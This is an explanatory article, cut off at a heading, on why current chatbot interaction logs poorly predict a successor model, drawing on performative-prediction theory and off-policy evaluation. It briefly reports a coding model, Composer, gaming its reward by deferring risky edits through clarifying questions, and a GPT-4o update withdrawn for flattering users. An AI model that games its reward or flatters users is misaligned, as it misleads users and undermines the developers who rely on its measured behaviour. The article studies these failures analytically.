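# Feedback loops and the limits of predicting a successor AI model from current deployment data

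## What do interaction logs record, and how do they reach the next model?

Companies that run AI chatbots keep interaction logs, which record users' messages, the model's replies and any feedback, such as a thumbs-up. Developers read the logs to learn what people want from the product, and use them as part of the training data for later models. They would also like to use the current model's logged behavior to predict how its successor, the model that replaces it, will behave.

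The current model helped to produce the log. It wrote every reply, and its replies affected what users typed next, which answers they praised and which conversations the developer kept for training. A different model's log will therefore be different, which makes forecasts based on the current log less accurate. How much less accurate depends on which part of the log the forecaster uses and how far ahead they forecast.

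### What one entry contains

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) divides each conversation into units made up of a conversation prefix, the model's reply, and the user's next message. The prefix is everything before the reply, including the user's latest message. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the model answers with a full sentence, and the user complains about the extra words. A longer conversation yields one unit for each reply that the user answers, and each prefix contains all the earlier units.

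A company's own log holds more than the conversation. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists prompts, outputs and feedback, along with the model's thinking steps, crash reports and the user's general location. Ratings are optional, so an entry may have none.

The current model's influence varies from one part of an entry to another:

| Part of the entry | Who writes it | What the current model has to do with it |
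|---|---|---|
| User's opening message | User | Indirect: people learn from experience what to ask and how to phrase it |
| Rest of the prefix | Both | Contains the model's earlier replies and the user's reactions to them |
| Reply | Current model | Entirely the model's work |
| User's next message | User | Responds to that reply; another reply might have drawn another message, or none |
| Rating | User | Judges only the reply the user saw |

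A user's past experience with the model influences even the first message in a conversation. Someone who has found the model bad at arithmetic stops asking it for help with it, and the log then shows little demand for arithmetic.

The user's next message is also hard to interpret, because it can mix a correction, a preference and a new request, as Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*. In their example, one message corrects a fact and sets a length limit, which any valid answer to the original task would have had to respect. It also asks for a kitchen analogy, which reflects the user's taste on that occasion, and for a poem unrelated to the reply. A developer who treats the whole message as a judgment of the reply will draw the wrong lessons from the last two requests. It is also hard to interpret the lack of a next message. Of the roughly 20,000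 real conversations that Kleine Buening and colleagues started from, about 6,000 ended after a single reply, and the logs don't show whether those users were satisfied or gave up.

### How the log gets into training

A chatbot starts as a base model, a network that has learned to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. The developer then trains it further to behave as an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps in this training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example replies, which makes similar replies more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores come from reward signals, which measure qualities the developer wants, such as correctness,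 safety and appeal to users. Either step can use data from interaction logs.

Fine-tuning requires example replies, which people or existing models can write. Human reviewers at Google read a subset of Gemini chats, judge the responses and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later responses. The reviewer writes a new reply, but to a conversation that the current model helped shape. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic training data, so some of what a successor inherits from its predecessors does not come through users.

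Ratings usually take a longer path, through a reward model, a second model that learns to predict how people would judge a reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes one built from the logs of the Meta AI chatbot, where users can hold a finger on a reply and choose a "Love" reaction. The researchers assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of history, the latest prompt, the reply, and a label of 1 for a Love reaction or 0 for none. A 0 can mean that the user disliked the reply, or that they liked it but didn't choose Love. The researchers duplicated or oversampled positive examples until these made up 10% of the data. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores replies that the new model writes, including some unlike any that users reacted to.

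Besides Love reactions, the Meta project used two more reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The helpfulness model learned from comparisons in which expert annotators saw two replies to the same prompt and picked the better one. The developer decides how to balance such signals. That decision matters a great deal, and the log does not contain it.

Developers can also reuse logged prompts without the replies that followed them. In reinforcement learning, the successor needs prompts to answer, and a prompt can be a logged conversation up to some point. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training material, and separately confirms that user interactions went into training. Although the successor writes its own answer, a prompt that ends partway through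 a conversation still contains the old model's earlier replies.

A newer method uses neither a rater nor a reward model. Kleine Buening and colleagues show the model the conversation before a logged reply, together with the user's next message, and compute how probable each word of the reply now is. Words that have become less probable are treated as mistakes, and training makes the model less likely to produce them. In the water example, those would be the surplus words after "yes". The team trained four small open models this way on 14,000 conversations in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written all the replies. So one model's logs can shape another developer's model as well as its own successor.

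Getting from interaction logs to a successor model can take months or hours. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, does it in hours for its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company serves a version of the model, turns users' responses into reward signals, updates the model, tests it and deploys the result, as often as every five hours. The cycle is short partly to keep the training data close to what the model being trained would itself produce.

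### Which conversations developers may use

Much of what a training log contains depends on consumer terms. On ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, training on conversations is on by default, but users can turn it off, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?*. Google may train on chats while a user's Keep Activity setting is on. In 2025, Anthropic began asking consumer users to choose whether to allow training. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) sets retention at five years for those who allow it and 30 days for those who don't. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude business customers' data from training by default, and all three companies offer a temporary or incognito mode whose chats they do not ordinarily train on.

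Ratings are an exception to these choices. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the entire conversation may be used for training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule, with storage for up to five years. At Google, feedback from a user with Keep Activity off includes up to the last 24 hours of that user's chats. So among people who refused training, only those who rate something can appear in the training data. People who rate are unlikely to be typical, and they are often reacting to the current model's reply.

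European law now gives outsiders a partial view of whether developers train on user interactions. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the form covers user interactions. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported using interactions with its other products, including ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but not interactions with Astra itself. This is expected for a successor, because almost nobody outside the company had used the model before release, while the public had used its predecessors for years. Anthropic reported using both kinds of data for Claude Opus 5, and added that it may use data from employees' work with internal versions. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists chats with Gemini Apps as a source of training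 data.

None of the three companies gives the number of conversations or their weight in training. In its preliminary analysis, *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab's tracker of these public summaries, had located 80 and counted 46 models for which it found none. An outsider can establish that logs are used to train successor models, but not how much they matter in that training.

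### The loop, with traffic as the example

The theory of models that change the data they are meant to predict is called performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) introduces it with a standard example, in which a traffic service predicts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to that route, and traffic there increases.

Suppose the service tends to underestimate traffic on back roads, in most towns and at most hours. That tendency is a disposition, meaning a model's inclination to behave in a certain way across a range of situations. A chatbot's inclination to flatter its users is another. Now suppose the engineers retrain the service every month on the latest traffic counts. This creates a feedback loop, in which the forecasts affect which roads drivers take, the drivers' choices change the counts, and the counts change the next forecasts.

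In this theory, the distribution map pairs each model that could be deployed with the data its deployment would produce. For the traffic service, it would pair every possible forecasting rule with the traffic that would follow. A month of traffic counts shows the map only for the rule in use that month, and an interaction log shows it only for the current model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note two simplifications in the basic version. It leaves out every other cause of change, such as roadworks or the news. It also assumes that a given model always produces the same data, whatever came before it, which is doubtful for people who have spent a year getting used to a particular chatbot.

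### Three forecasts

"Predicting the next model from current data" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one cannot be used as evidence for another.

The shortest-range forecast is of how a candidate model, a successor that the developer has trained but not yet released, will behave after release. The developer can run the candidate on the beginnings of old conversations and read its answers, or give it to a small group of users and compare them with users of the old model in an A/B test. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about what users will ask the candidate and where its conversations will go after a few turns. These tests also detect only what somebody thought to measure. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users had done well in such tests.

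It is more ambitious to forecast what a future model will be like after training on these logs, because that model can't be run yet and the logs are only one of the things that shape it. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on the same 14,000 conversations, and the results varied. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of how often a judge prefers a model's replies to a reference model's, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 37.9 to 46.1, while the larger Qwen3-8B gained 2.6 points and one version of Olmo3-7B gained 0.9. On a set of hard prompts, Qwen3-4B got slightly worse while Qwen3-8B improved. Such a forecast therefore requires evidence about training, from earlier runs or small experiments, as well as the logs.

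The longest-range forecasts are about where several rounds of deployment and retraining will lead. Only the first round's log exists, since later logs will come from conversations with models that nobody has built, so most of the evidence is theory and simulation. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that repeated retraining can settle at a stable point, which they compare to an echo chamber. At that point, retraining a model on the data it generates leaves it unchanged, though a better model may exist. The proof requires conditions that nobody has shown to hold for chatbots.

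Few published histories follow a real product over many rounds. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports on seven successive versions of a chat model between January and July 2024. In human evaluations against GPT-4o, a measure the developers had chosen, the model's score rose steadily from 37.4% for the third version to 46.2% for the seventh. But before the full launch, the developers picked versions mainly by offline tests, with small A/B tests on three of them, so ordinary users probably had little influence on the series' direction.

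Composer's users had far more influence. Part of its reward came from the edits it made to users' code, with no penalty for code it did not write. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer at one point learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and that its editing rate would have fallen steeply without intervention. The team found the problem by monitoring the live model and changed the reward.

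## Why can one generation of logs not show how strong the feedback is?

Suppose the current model flatters its users a little, and its logs show that users reward even more flattering responses. The users may have liked flattery all along, or the model may have accustomed them to it, in which case a blunter model's logs would show less demand for flattery. Both explanations can fit the same logs exactly, but they predict different results if the developer keeps retraining.

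### Retraining and stable points

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also titled *Performative Prediction*, analyze the simplest form of retraining. A developer deploys a model, collects the resulting data, finds the model with the lowest average loss on those data, deploys that one, and repeats the process. Loss is a measure of error, such as the squared gap between prediction and outcome. The researchers call a model performatively stable if retraining on the data from its own deployment leaves it unchanged.

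"Performative Prediction" uses a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast to show how a stable model can fall short of the best one. As an illustration, suppose the coin would naturally land heads 70% of the time, and any forecast shifts that probability toward the predicted side by a quarter of the forecast's distance from 50%. Retraining settles at a forecast of about 77%, and the coin then lands heads about 77% of the time. A forecast of 90% has a lower average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 80% of the time, because the higher forecast makes the coin more biased and its flips easier to predict.

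A model can therefore achieve a low loss by fitting the data as they are now, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by shifting the data in its favor, which they call steering. A developer can use the current log to calculate how well any proposed successor fits today's data, but not how far the successor would shift those data, because that depends on a part of the distribution map that the log does not cover.

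Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model when the model's influence on the data is small. They measure this influence by sensitivity, the most the data can shift for a given change in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The proof also requires the loss to be smooth, meaning that a small shift in the data changes the training signal only a little, and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least some minimum amount. Each round of retraining leaves at most a fraction ρ of the distance to the stable model, where ρ is the sensitivity times the smoothness constant, divided by the minimum curvature. At ρ = 0.5, ten rounds shrink that distance at least a thousandfold.

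If ρ is 1 or more, or if the loss lacks one of the two properties, retraining may never settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives no guarantee for plain retraining in those cases. A developer with logs from only one model can't work out ρ, because it depends on sensitivity, which measures how the data differs between models.

Retraining can also cycle forever without settling on a model. In another example from the 2020 paper, the outcome is always 1 when the prediction is below one half, and always 0 otherwise. A model that predicts 0 produces outcomes of 1, so retraining yields a model that predicts 1, which produces outcomes of 0, and the cycle repeats. No stable model exists. Outcomes jump in this way whenever people act on a cutoff, as doctors do when they treat every patient above a certain predicted risk. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing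 Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". Their method requires no such restrictions and reaches a weaker kind of stability by choosing at random among several models. It still uses many deployments, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and they prove that at high accuracy no method can do much better in the worst case.

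### One log, four futures

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, allows the model's influence to be strong but assumes a simple form for it. The average outcome in the log is s + βh, where h is the deployed model's score and s is the stable signal, the part of the outcome that would be the same whichever model was deployed. The feedback strength, β, is how much the outcome moves when the model's score moves by one. Hardt's example is a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video. A video's quality contributes s. The site also displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which makes people watch them longer, and that contributes βh.

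If the developer trains a new model to match these averages, using squared loss and no penalties, the new model's score is f(t+1) = s + βf(t), where f(t) is the score of the model in generation t, s is the stable signal, and β is the share of the previous model's score that carries over.

To apply this to a chatbot, suppose the developer scores replies for flattery on a scale where 0 is neutral. The current model averages 0.2. Users' ratings and reactions, converted to the same scale, favor an average of 0.5, so a successor trained to match them will score 0.5. The log supplies a single equation, s + 0.2β = 0.5, with two unknowns. Any value of β will do, as long as s makes up the rest. Four of the possible pairs are:

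| Stable signal s | Feedback strength β | Current model | Successor | Model after that | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| 0.32 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 3.2 |

The long-run value is s/(1 − β), the score at which retraining changes nothing. With β = 0.9, the score closes only a tenth of the remaining gap each generation, so after ten retrainings it would be about 2.15 and still rising. With β = 1 and s = 0.3, which also fits the log, the score would keep rising by 0.3 every generation. The negative β describes users who tire of flattery as they get more of it, much as drivers fill up a road that the traffic service has recommended. So we can't tell from the log even whether flattery will rise or fall after the successor.

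Ten times as many conversations would give the developer a more precise estimate of the average of 0.5 but no more information about β. This is a failure of identification, meaning that even an unlimited amount of this kind of data could not determine β.

The successor's score is the same in every row, so a forecast one generation ahead doesn't require β, provided that the model's form is right and the developer trains the successor as planned. The value of β starts to matter with the generation after the successor.

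*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in a simulation of a lender. The lender charges more interest to people it predicts will default. The higher rates drive away safer borrowers, so the remaining pool becomes riskier. In each of 10,000 runs, the researchers used one round of data to calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Under strong feedback, the interval contained the next model in 95% of runs but the long-run stable model in 4.4%.

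Even mild feedback made the one-round interval miss too often. In another of their experiments, a small program called a router sends each question to a language model in either a fast mode or a slow one. The system tries five answers, and the mode that produced the best one becomes the router's next training label. Near the stable point, changing the deployed router shifted the next one by only about 7% as much. The one-round interval still missed the long-run router in 15% of runs, three times as often as it should have. With 10,000 questions, the interval was so narrow that a small systematic shift was enough to put the true value outside it.

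### Three models in a row

With a second generation of logs, the developer can calculate the strength of the feedback, β, if nothing else changes. Subtracting Hardt's equation for one round from his equation for the next cancels the stable signal and shows that each change in the score is β times the previous change. If three successive models score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.65, the changes are 0.3 and 0.15, so β is 0.15/0.3 = 0.5. The stable signal is then 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the long-run score is 0.8. Hardt points out that the developer could then jump straight to the stable point instead of waiting for retraining to reach it.

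The developer has to deploy only the first two models, since it can train and score the third before release. But it can't learn how strong the feedback was until it has released the successor and collected its logs.

Small errors in the measured scores can change the estimate a lot. If the third model's measured score were 0.60 instead of 0.65, the estimated long-run score would be 0.65. If it were 0.70, the estimate would be 1.1. The calculation also works only if the score has changed between models. At a stable point all three scores are equal, so the formula divides zero by zero and any value of β fits. A developer therefore can't learn from a product that looks settled how it would respond to a change.

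Traits can also affect one another. For example, a model that flatters more might lead users to expect longer replies. Hardt's version for several traits replaces β with a matrix, a grid of numbers for the effect of each trait on every other. To fill in the grid, a developer needs the changes from one model to the next to differ in direction as well as size. That takes at least four successive models for two traits and at least twelve for ten.

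All of this assumes that s and β stay the same from one generation to the next. The scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.65 could also arise without feedback. The stable signal could have been 0.5 while the first model was in use, then risen to 0.65 during the second model's deployment because the product had attracted new users who enjoy flattery. The formula would still give β = 0.5 and a long-run score of 0.8, but the score would stay at 0.65 unless the users changed again. Hardt shows that whenever s or β varies over time, each change in the score combines feedback with drift, so the ratio of two changes no longer isolates β.

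A fourth model offers a partial check. If β is a constant 0.5, the next score should be 0.725, and a very different score would show that something else is going on. A matching score would be weaker evidence, because drift that slows down at the right pace produces the same sequence. More generations don't solve the problem by themselves, because if s and β can both change freely, each new generation adds one equation and two unknowns.

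Drift is normal for chatbots. Between releases, developers change the base model and the balance between reward signals. They also change which users' conversations they may train on, as Anthropic did in 2025. Any of these changes can raise or lower the successor's score even if users respond to a given model the same way as before. A forecaster who looks only at the scores could mistake the resulting difference for feedback.

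When Gao and colleagues don't already know how the data respond to the model, they estimate the response within a single round rather than by comparing generations. Alongside the current model, they deploy slightly altered versions of it, one for each parameter. Slow drift should affect all the versions alike because they run in the same round. This is practical for a model with five parameters but not for one with billions, so a chatbot developer would have to vary a few traits instead.

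### Looking for feedback inside one log

Within one log, the current model flatters more in some conversations than in others, so one might try to estimate β by comparing them. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies when comparisons of this kind work.

Their method fits a second model that predicts the outcome from both the facts about a person and the deployed model's prediction about that person. If this second model correctly separates the two effects, an analyst can give it an untested model's predictions and get the outcomes to expect. Leaving out the predictions causes an error whenever there is feedback and the new model's predictions differ from the old one's. In a linear version of the problem, this error grows with the square of the feedback strength and with the average squared difference between the two models'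 predictions.

Recording the predictions is not enough, however, because most predictive models always give the same output for the same input. A lender's model, for instance, assigns everyone with the same credit file the same risk score, and so the same interest rate. The data never show how those borrowers would have fared at a different rate. A default might be due entirely to what is in the file or partly to the high rate, and both explanations fit the records equally well. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that in this situation the effect of the predictions cannot be identified without further assumptions.

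They also showed that ignoring this can make forecasts worse. Using US Census data on income, they simulated feedback from a linear model without any randomness, then tried to forecast outcomes under a different model. The method that used the recorded predictions attributed the whole outcome to them and had a larger error than a method that left them out.

One generation of logs can show how strong the feedback is if the deployed model's output varies randomly. If the chatbot answered identical prompts with a flattery score of 0.1 half the time and 0.3 the other half, and the logged outcomes averaged 0.45 and 0.55 respectively, then a 0.2 difference in flattery produced a 0.1 difference in the outcome, so β would be 0.5. The random variation has to cover whatever the new model would do, because data on scores of 0.1 and 0.3 do not directly show what happens at 0.9.

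An analyst can also identify the predictions' effect on outcomes without randomness if the deployed model is more complicated than the direct relationship between the facts and the outcome. Suppose income's direct effect on defaults follows a straight line, while the lender's predictions follow a curve. Any curvature in the defaults must then come from the predictions. This works only if the analyst is right about the straight line and the effect of the prediction adds to the effect of the facts.

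A similar method works when predictions fall into categories. If the lender approves everyone above a cutoff, people just above and just below it are nearly alike except for the decision, so a jump in outcomes at the cutoff measures the decision's effect. Extending that estimate to people far from the cutoff again requires the two effects to be additive.

In the researchers' simulations, each of these conditions let the method match the accuracy of a model trained directly on the new model's data. With 200,000 examples, even a little noise in the predictions was enough. With 5,000, the errors grew as the new model moved further from the old one, and the researchers recommend changing a model in small steps instead of forecasting for one very different from the current model.

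A chatbot already has some of the necessary randomness because it usually picks its words partly by chance. The same conversation prefix can receive different replies, and the log records which one the user saw. A developer can use these records to learn something about how users' reactions differ between more and less flattering replies.

That is a narrower question than how users would respond to a more flattering model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that predictions do not alter the facts about people that the model takes as input. In a conversation, the corresponding input is the prefix, and the model wrote part of it. They also assume that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else. When it does, changing one person's prediction doesn't reliably show what would happen if a new model were deployed for everybody. A user who gets one flattering reply among many plain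 ones has not used a flattering model for a year or heard from friends that the chatbot praises everything. The β from randomized replies leaves out those slower effects, which may be larger.

### What survives strong feedback

Hardt's paper also shows that a developer who can't measure β may still be able to control its effect, and that retraining can then recover part of the stable signal even when the model's influence is many times stronger.

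Regularization, which here means adding a penalty for large scores, can make retraining converge. With a penalty of size δ, the update becomes f(t+1) = (s + βf(t))/(1 + δ), and retraining converges whenever the size of β is less than 1 + δ. If β is 3, retraining without a penalty triples the distance from the fixed point every round, but with δ = 6 the scores settle at a quarter of the stable signal s. The penalty shrinks every score in the same proportion, so it preserves the ranking of items or traits by their stable signals but changes the amounts.

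Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often penalize departures from the model they started with. In Hardt's equation, if that starting model is the current model, the penalty makes each step smaller but does not move the fixed point. If β is above 1, the scores still diverge from that point.

Another way is to rescale all the scores to a fixed overall size after each round, which suits rankings and other products where only the order matters. Hardt proves that for any positive β, the scores then converge to the direction of the stable signal, so their relative sizes are right, unless they start in exactly the opposite direction. If a click depends 90% on the model's own ranking and 10% on the item's quality, retraining still ends up ranking by quality.

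The deployed scores may take a while to align with the stable signal. If the two, viewed as vectors, start at right angles, meaning that the model's ranking is unrelated to quality, Hardt's bound guarantees an angle of at most 38 degrees after ten rounds and 11 degrees after 22. At one release every five hours, the fastest pace that Cursor reports for Composer, 22 rounds take less than five days. A company that releases a new chatbot every two months would need almost four years, and its users' tastes would have to stay the same during that time.

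The result is also less reassuring if feedback is stronger for some traits than for others. Suppose accuracy has a stable signal of 0.4 and a β of 0.5, while flattery has a stable signal of 0.3 and a β of 0.8. Without the model's influence, users care more about accuracy, but unpenalized retraining ends with accuracy at 0.8 and flattery at 1.5. A penalty of δ = 1 would barely restore the original order, with accuracy at 0.27 and flattery at 0.25. The developer needs at least a rough idea of the β values to know how large a penalty is enough.

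A stable signal isn't necessarily a good one, either. If people enjoy flattery whichever model they use, flattery is part of s, and well-behaved retraining will produce a model that flatters. The result better supports predictions about which traits will prevail in a successor in the long run than predictions about how strong each trait will be.

### How well does a straight line fit a chatbot?

Hardt's equation implies that each extra unit of flattery has the same effect as the last. This can't be literally true of many things that developers measure. If the score were the share of replies that contain flattery, the long-run value of 3.2 in the table would be impossible, because a share can't exceed 1.

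Changing the scale solves this problem. Hardt shows that the same recursion holds for yes-or-no outcomes if s + βh gives the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Log-odds have no upper limit, but the corresponding probabilities stay between 0 and 1. On this scale, the long-run values of 0.5, 0.8 and 3.2 correspond to flattery in 62%, 69% and 96% of replies. The forecasts still diverge, but none exceeds 100%. Hardt proves a similar result for other curves, as long as the developer's training loss matches the curve that users follow.

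Sudden jumps are harder to account for. A user may tolerate flattery up to a point and then quit, but across millions of users with different limits, the average should change smoothly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that models of people gaming a classifier produce sharp jumps when they assume everyone is perfectly rational and reacts alike. These jumps often don't match reality, and adding noise to the responses leads to more robust conclusions. The developer's decisions don't average out. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, one decision changed the model for everyone who had it, and no value of β would have made that predictable from user data.

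The equation also requires the same kinds of input to keep appearing. Hardt's result still holds if a new model makes some prompts much more common and others rare, but not if any prompts disappear or new ones appear. Chatbot users routinely violate this condition. If they all give up asking the current model for arithmetic, its log provides no evidence of how they would react to a successor that is good at it.

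The logs also leave out people who don't use the product. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's effect on the people in the data, such as an app's existing users, from its effect on the wider population of possible users. In the worst case, existing users behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite. If a chatbot's remaining users all liked flattery, its logs would seem to confirm that flattery is popular.

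Hardt also assumes that each new model fits its training data exactly. Real training is less predictable. Kleine Buening and colleagues' four models, for example, improved unevenly. Even the successor's score of 0.5 in the worked example is therefore uncertain.

The straight line is still useful over a short enough range, where most smooth curves are close to straight and β is the slope of the curve near the current model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also report a result by Lin and Zrnic on choosing a model when its deployment changes the data. With little data, a simple but slightly wrong account of the distribution map can lead to better choices than methods that assume almost nothing about its form. But collecting more data never removes the part of the error that comes from assuming the wrong form. In the worked example, a developer who has logs from models scoring 0.2 and 0.5 has some basis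 for forecasting 0.65. A forecast of 3.2 is more than six times the highest score that any user has encountered, and the true curve may bend away from the line long before that.

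## Can logs from the old model be reweighted to evaluate a new one?

A developer with a finished candidate model wants to know how users would rate its replies, which is a narrower question than where several rounds of retraining will lead. The log contains many ratings, but they are for the current model's replies. Off-policy evaluation methods use data collected while one model was in use to estimate how another would perform. In this field, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a chatbot's policy is the probability it gives to each possible reply to a prompt.

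Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, applied the idea to the auctions that choose ads for Bing's search results. Testing a change on live traffic typically took a couple of months, and engineers had to build the whole change first. The researchers wanted to use data that Bing already had to answer a counterfactual question, namely how the ad system would have performed if a different model had been running when the data was collected.

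Simple comparisons within a log can give the wrong answer. A comparison of two treatments for kidney stones had the same problem. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%, yet surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had mostly used the less invasive procedure on small stones, which are easier to treat. This is confounding, the bias that arises when another factor affects both which option people get and how well it works. Bing's click data contained a similar reversal, probably because people looking for something to buy clicked more on every ad.

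Random assignment removes confounding because the result of a coin toss does not depend on the size of a patient's stones. Reweighting relies on the same independence.

### How the weights work

Suppose that when users ask for feedback on their writing, the current model chooses at random, praising it 80% of the time and criticizing it 20%. Users approve of 70% of the praise and 50% of the criticism, so the approval rate in the log is 66%. The candidate would praise 40% of the time and criticize 60%.

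Each logged reply gets an importance weight, which is the candidate's probability of giving that reply divided by the current model's. Praise gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and criticism gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. In a log of 100 conversations, the 80 with praise count as 40 and the 20 with criticism count as 60, which is the mix the candidate would have produced. The weighted approval rate is 58%.

The developer did not need to know why users approve of a reply. But if the old model had never given criticism, its log would contain no reactions to criticism, and calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. The method therefore needs overlap, meaning that the old model's log must contain the kinds of replies the new model would give.

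The overlap can also be too small to give a reliable estimate. In the example, 20 critical replies supply 60% of the total weight, so chance variation among them has a larger effect on the result. Analysts often measure this loss of precision with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 50, so the 100 logged conversations give an estimate about as precise as 50 conversations with the candidate would.

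When a few weights are very large, a few replies can dominate the estimate. Bottou and colleagues drop the replies with the largest weights, then calculate the most that the missing part could have contributed. This separates uncertainty caused by a small log, which more data of the same kind will reduce, from uncertainty caused by the old system rarely doing what the new one would do. In the second case, the developer should change how the system collects data.

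Reweighting worked well in a test on Bing. An ad needs a minimum score, called a reserve, to appear above the search results. For five weeks, Bing multiplied the reserves on each page by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, and the researchers collected data on 22 million pages. They reweighted this data to estimate what would happen at other reserve levels. On a separate slice of traffic, Bing lowered the reserves by about 18%, and the number of ads, clicks and revenue per page closely matched the estimates.

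Conditions were favorable, however, because the researchers had randomized a single number and knew the exact probability of every value. They also excluded feedback by asking only how the system would have performed "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". To match that question, Bing randomized individual page views rather than people, so nobody consistently experienced the altered system. The test confirmed that reweighting can predict immediate clicks, but it could not show whether users who saw more ads for a month would start ignoring them.

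### Long replies make the weights explode

A chatbot writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The importance weight is therefore also a product, in which each token contributes the candidate's probability of choosing it divided by the current model's. If the candidate is 1% more likely than the current model to choose each token of a 500-token reply, the weight is 1.01^500, or about 145. If it is 1% less likely to choose each token, the weight is about 0.0066, so the first reply counts about 22,000 times as much as the second.

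Small differences in random directions mostly cancel. If each token randomly multiplies or divides the weight by 1.01, the weight of a 500-token reply will typically be between 0.8 and 1.25. With a factor of 1.2 per token, the typical range widens to between about 1/60 and 60.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested whether reweighting works despite this problem. They took 4,961 opening prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models, and collected replies from five configurations. The logging model was Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The others were the same setup with a different random seed, the same model with another system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a deliberately unhelpful version. GPT-5 scored every reply, and the researchers treated its scores as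 the truth.

With raw weights, reweighting put pairs of configurations in the right order 38% of the time, worse than chance. Stabilizing the weights, by replacing them with smoother ones that depend on a cheaper judge's score for each reply, raised accuracy only to 47%. When each configuration instead wrote fresh replies and a calibrated version of the cheaper judge scored them, accuracy was 94%.

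The stabilized weights looked healthy by the usual measure:

| Configuration compared with the logging model | Effective sample size, raw weights | Effective sample size, stabilized | Coverage | Estimated increase in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and prompt, different seed | 26% | 99% | 80% | 1.9× |
| Same model, different system prompt | 0.6% | 95% | 49% | 61× |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 19% | 24× |
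| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 85% | 26% | 38× |

Raw weights reduced nearly 5,000 replies to the equivalent of 20 to 35 for the three configurations that actually differed from the logging model. Stabilizing the weights made them more even but couldn't add replies that the logging model had not written.

The coverage column measures that gap. For each configuration, Landesberg and Narayan define a region of typical replies, which contains the 90% of its own replies with the highest probability per token. Coverage is the share of logged replies that fall in this region. It was only 19% for the larger model and 49% for the original model with a different system prompt. The researchers recommend against relying on reweighted logs when coverage is below 70%, and only the configuration with a new seed reached that level.

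They also prove a lower limit on the error of any estimate of this kind. The standard error, the typical size of the estimate's random error, is at least

(σα/√(βn)) × √(1 + χ²),

where n is the number of logged replies, α is the share of the new model's replies that fall in the region, β is the share of logged replies that do, and σ is the smallest spread in the scores there. The χ² term measures how differently the two models distribute their replies within the region. Poor coverage means a small β, which makes the limit larger. More data still helps, but slowly: offsetting a 24-fold increase in standard error takes about 576 times as many logged replies. Coverage also shrinks exponentially as replies get longer, so developers can't expect larger logs to keep up.

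Most of the 24- to 61-fold increase in this experiment comes from the mismatch within the region. With α at 0.9, coverage of 19–49% accounts for a factor of only about 1.3 to 2.1. The estimates of the mismatch, however, depend on reply probabilities that were unreliable. The configuration with a new seed was identical to the logging model, so its effective sample size should have been 100%, but it was 26%. The researchers attribute this to problems such as rounding errors and inconsistent output from the service they used to compute the probabilities, and they could not fully separate these errors from poor overlap. A developer could avoid much of the error by recording the exact probabilities while its own model is writing, but long replies would still overlap poorly.

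### Running the candidate instead

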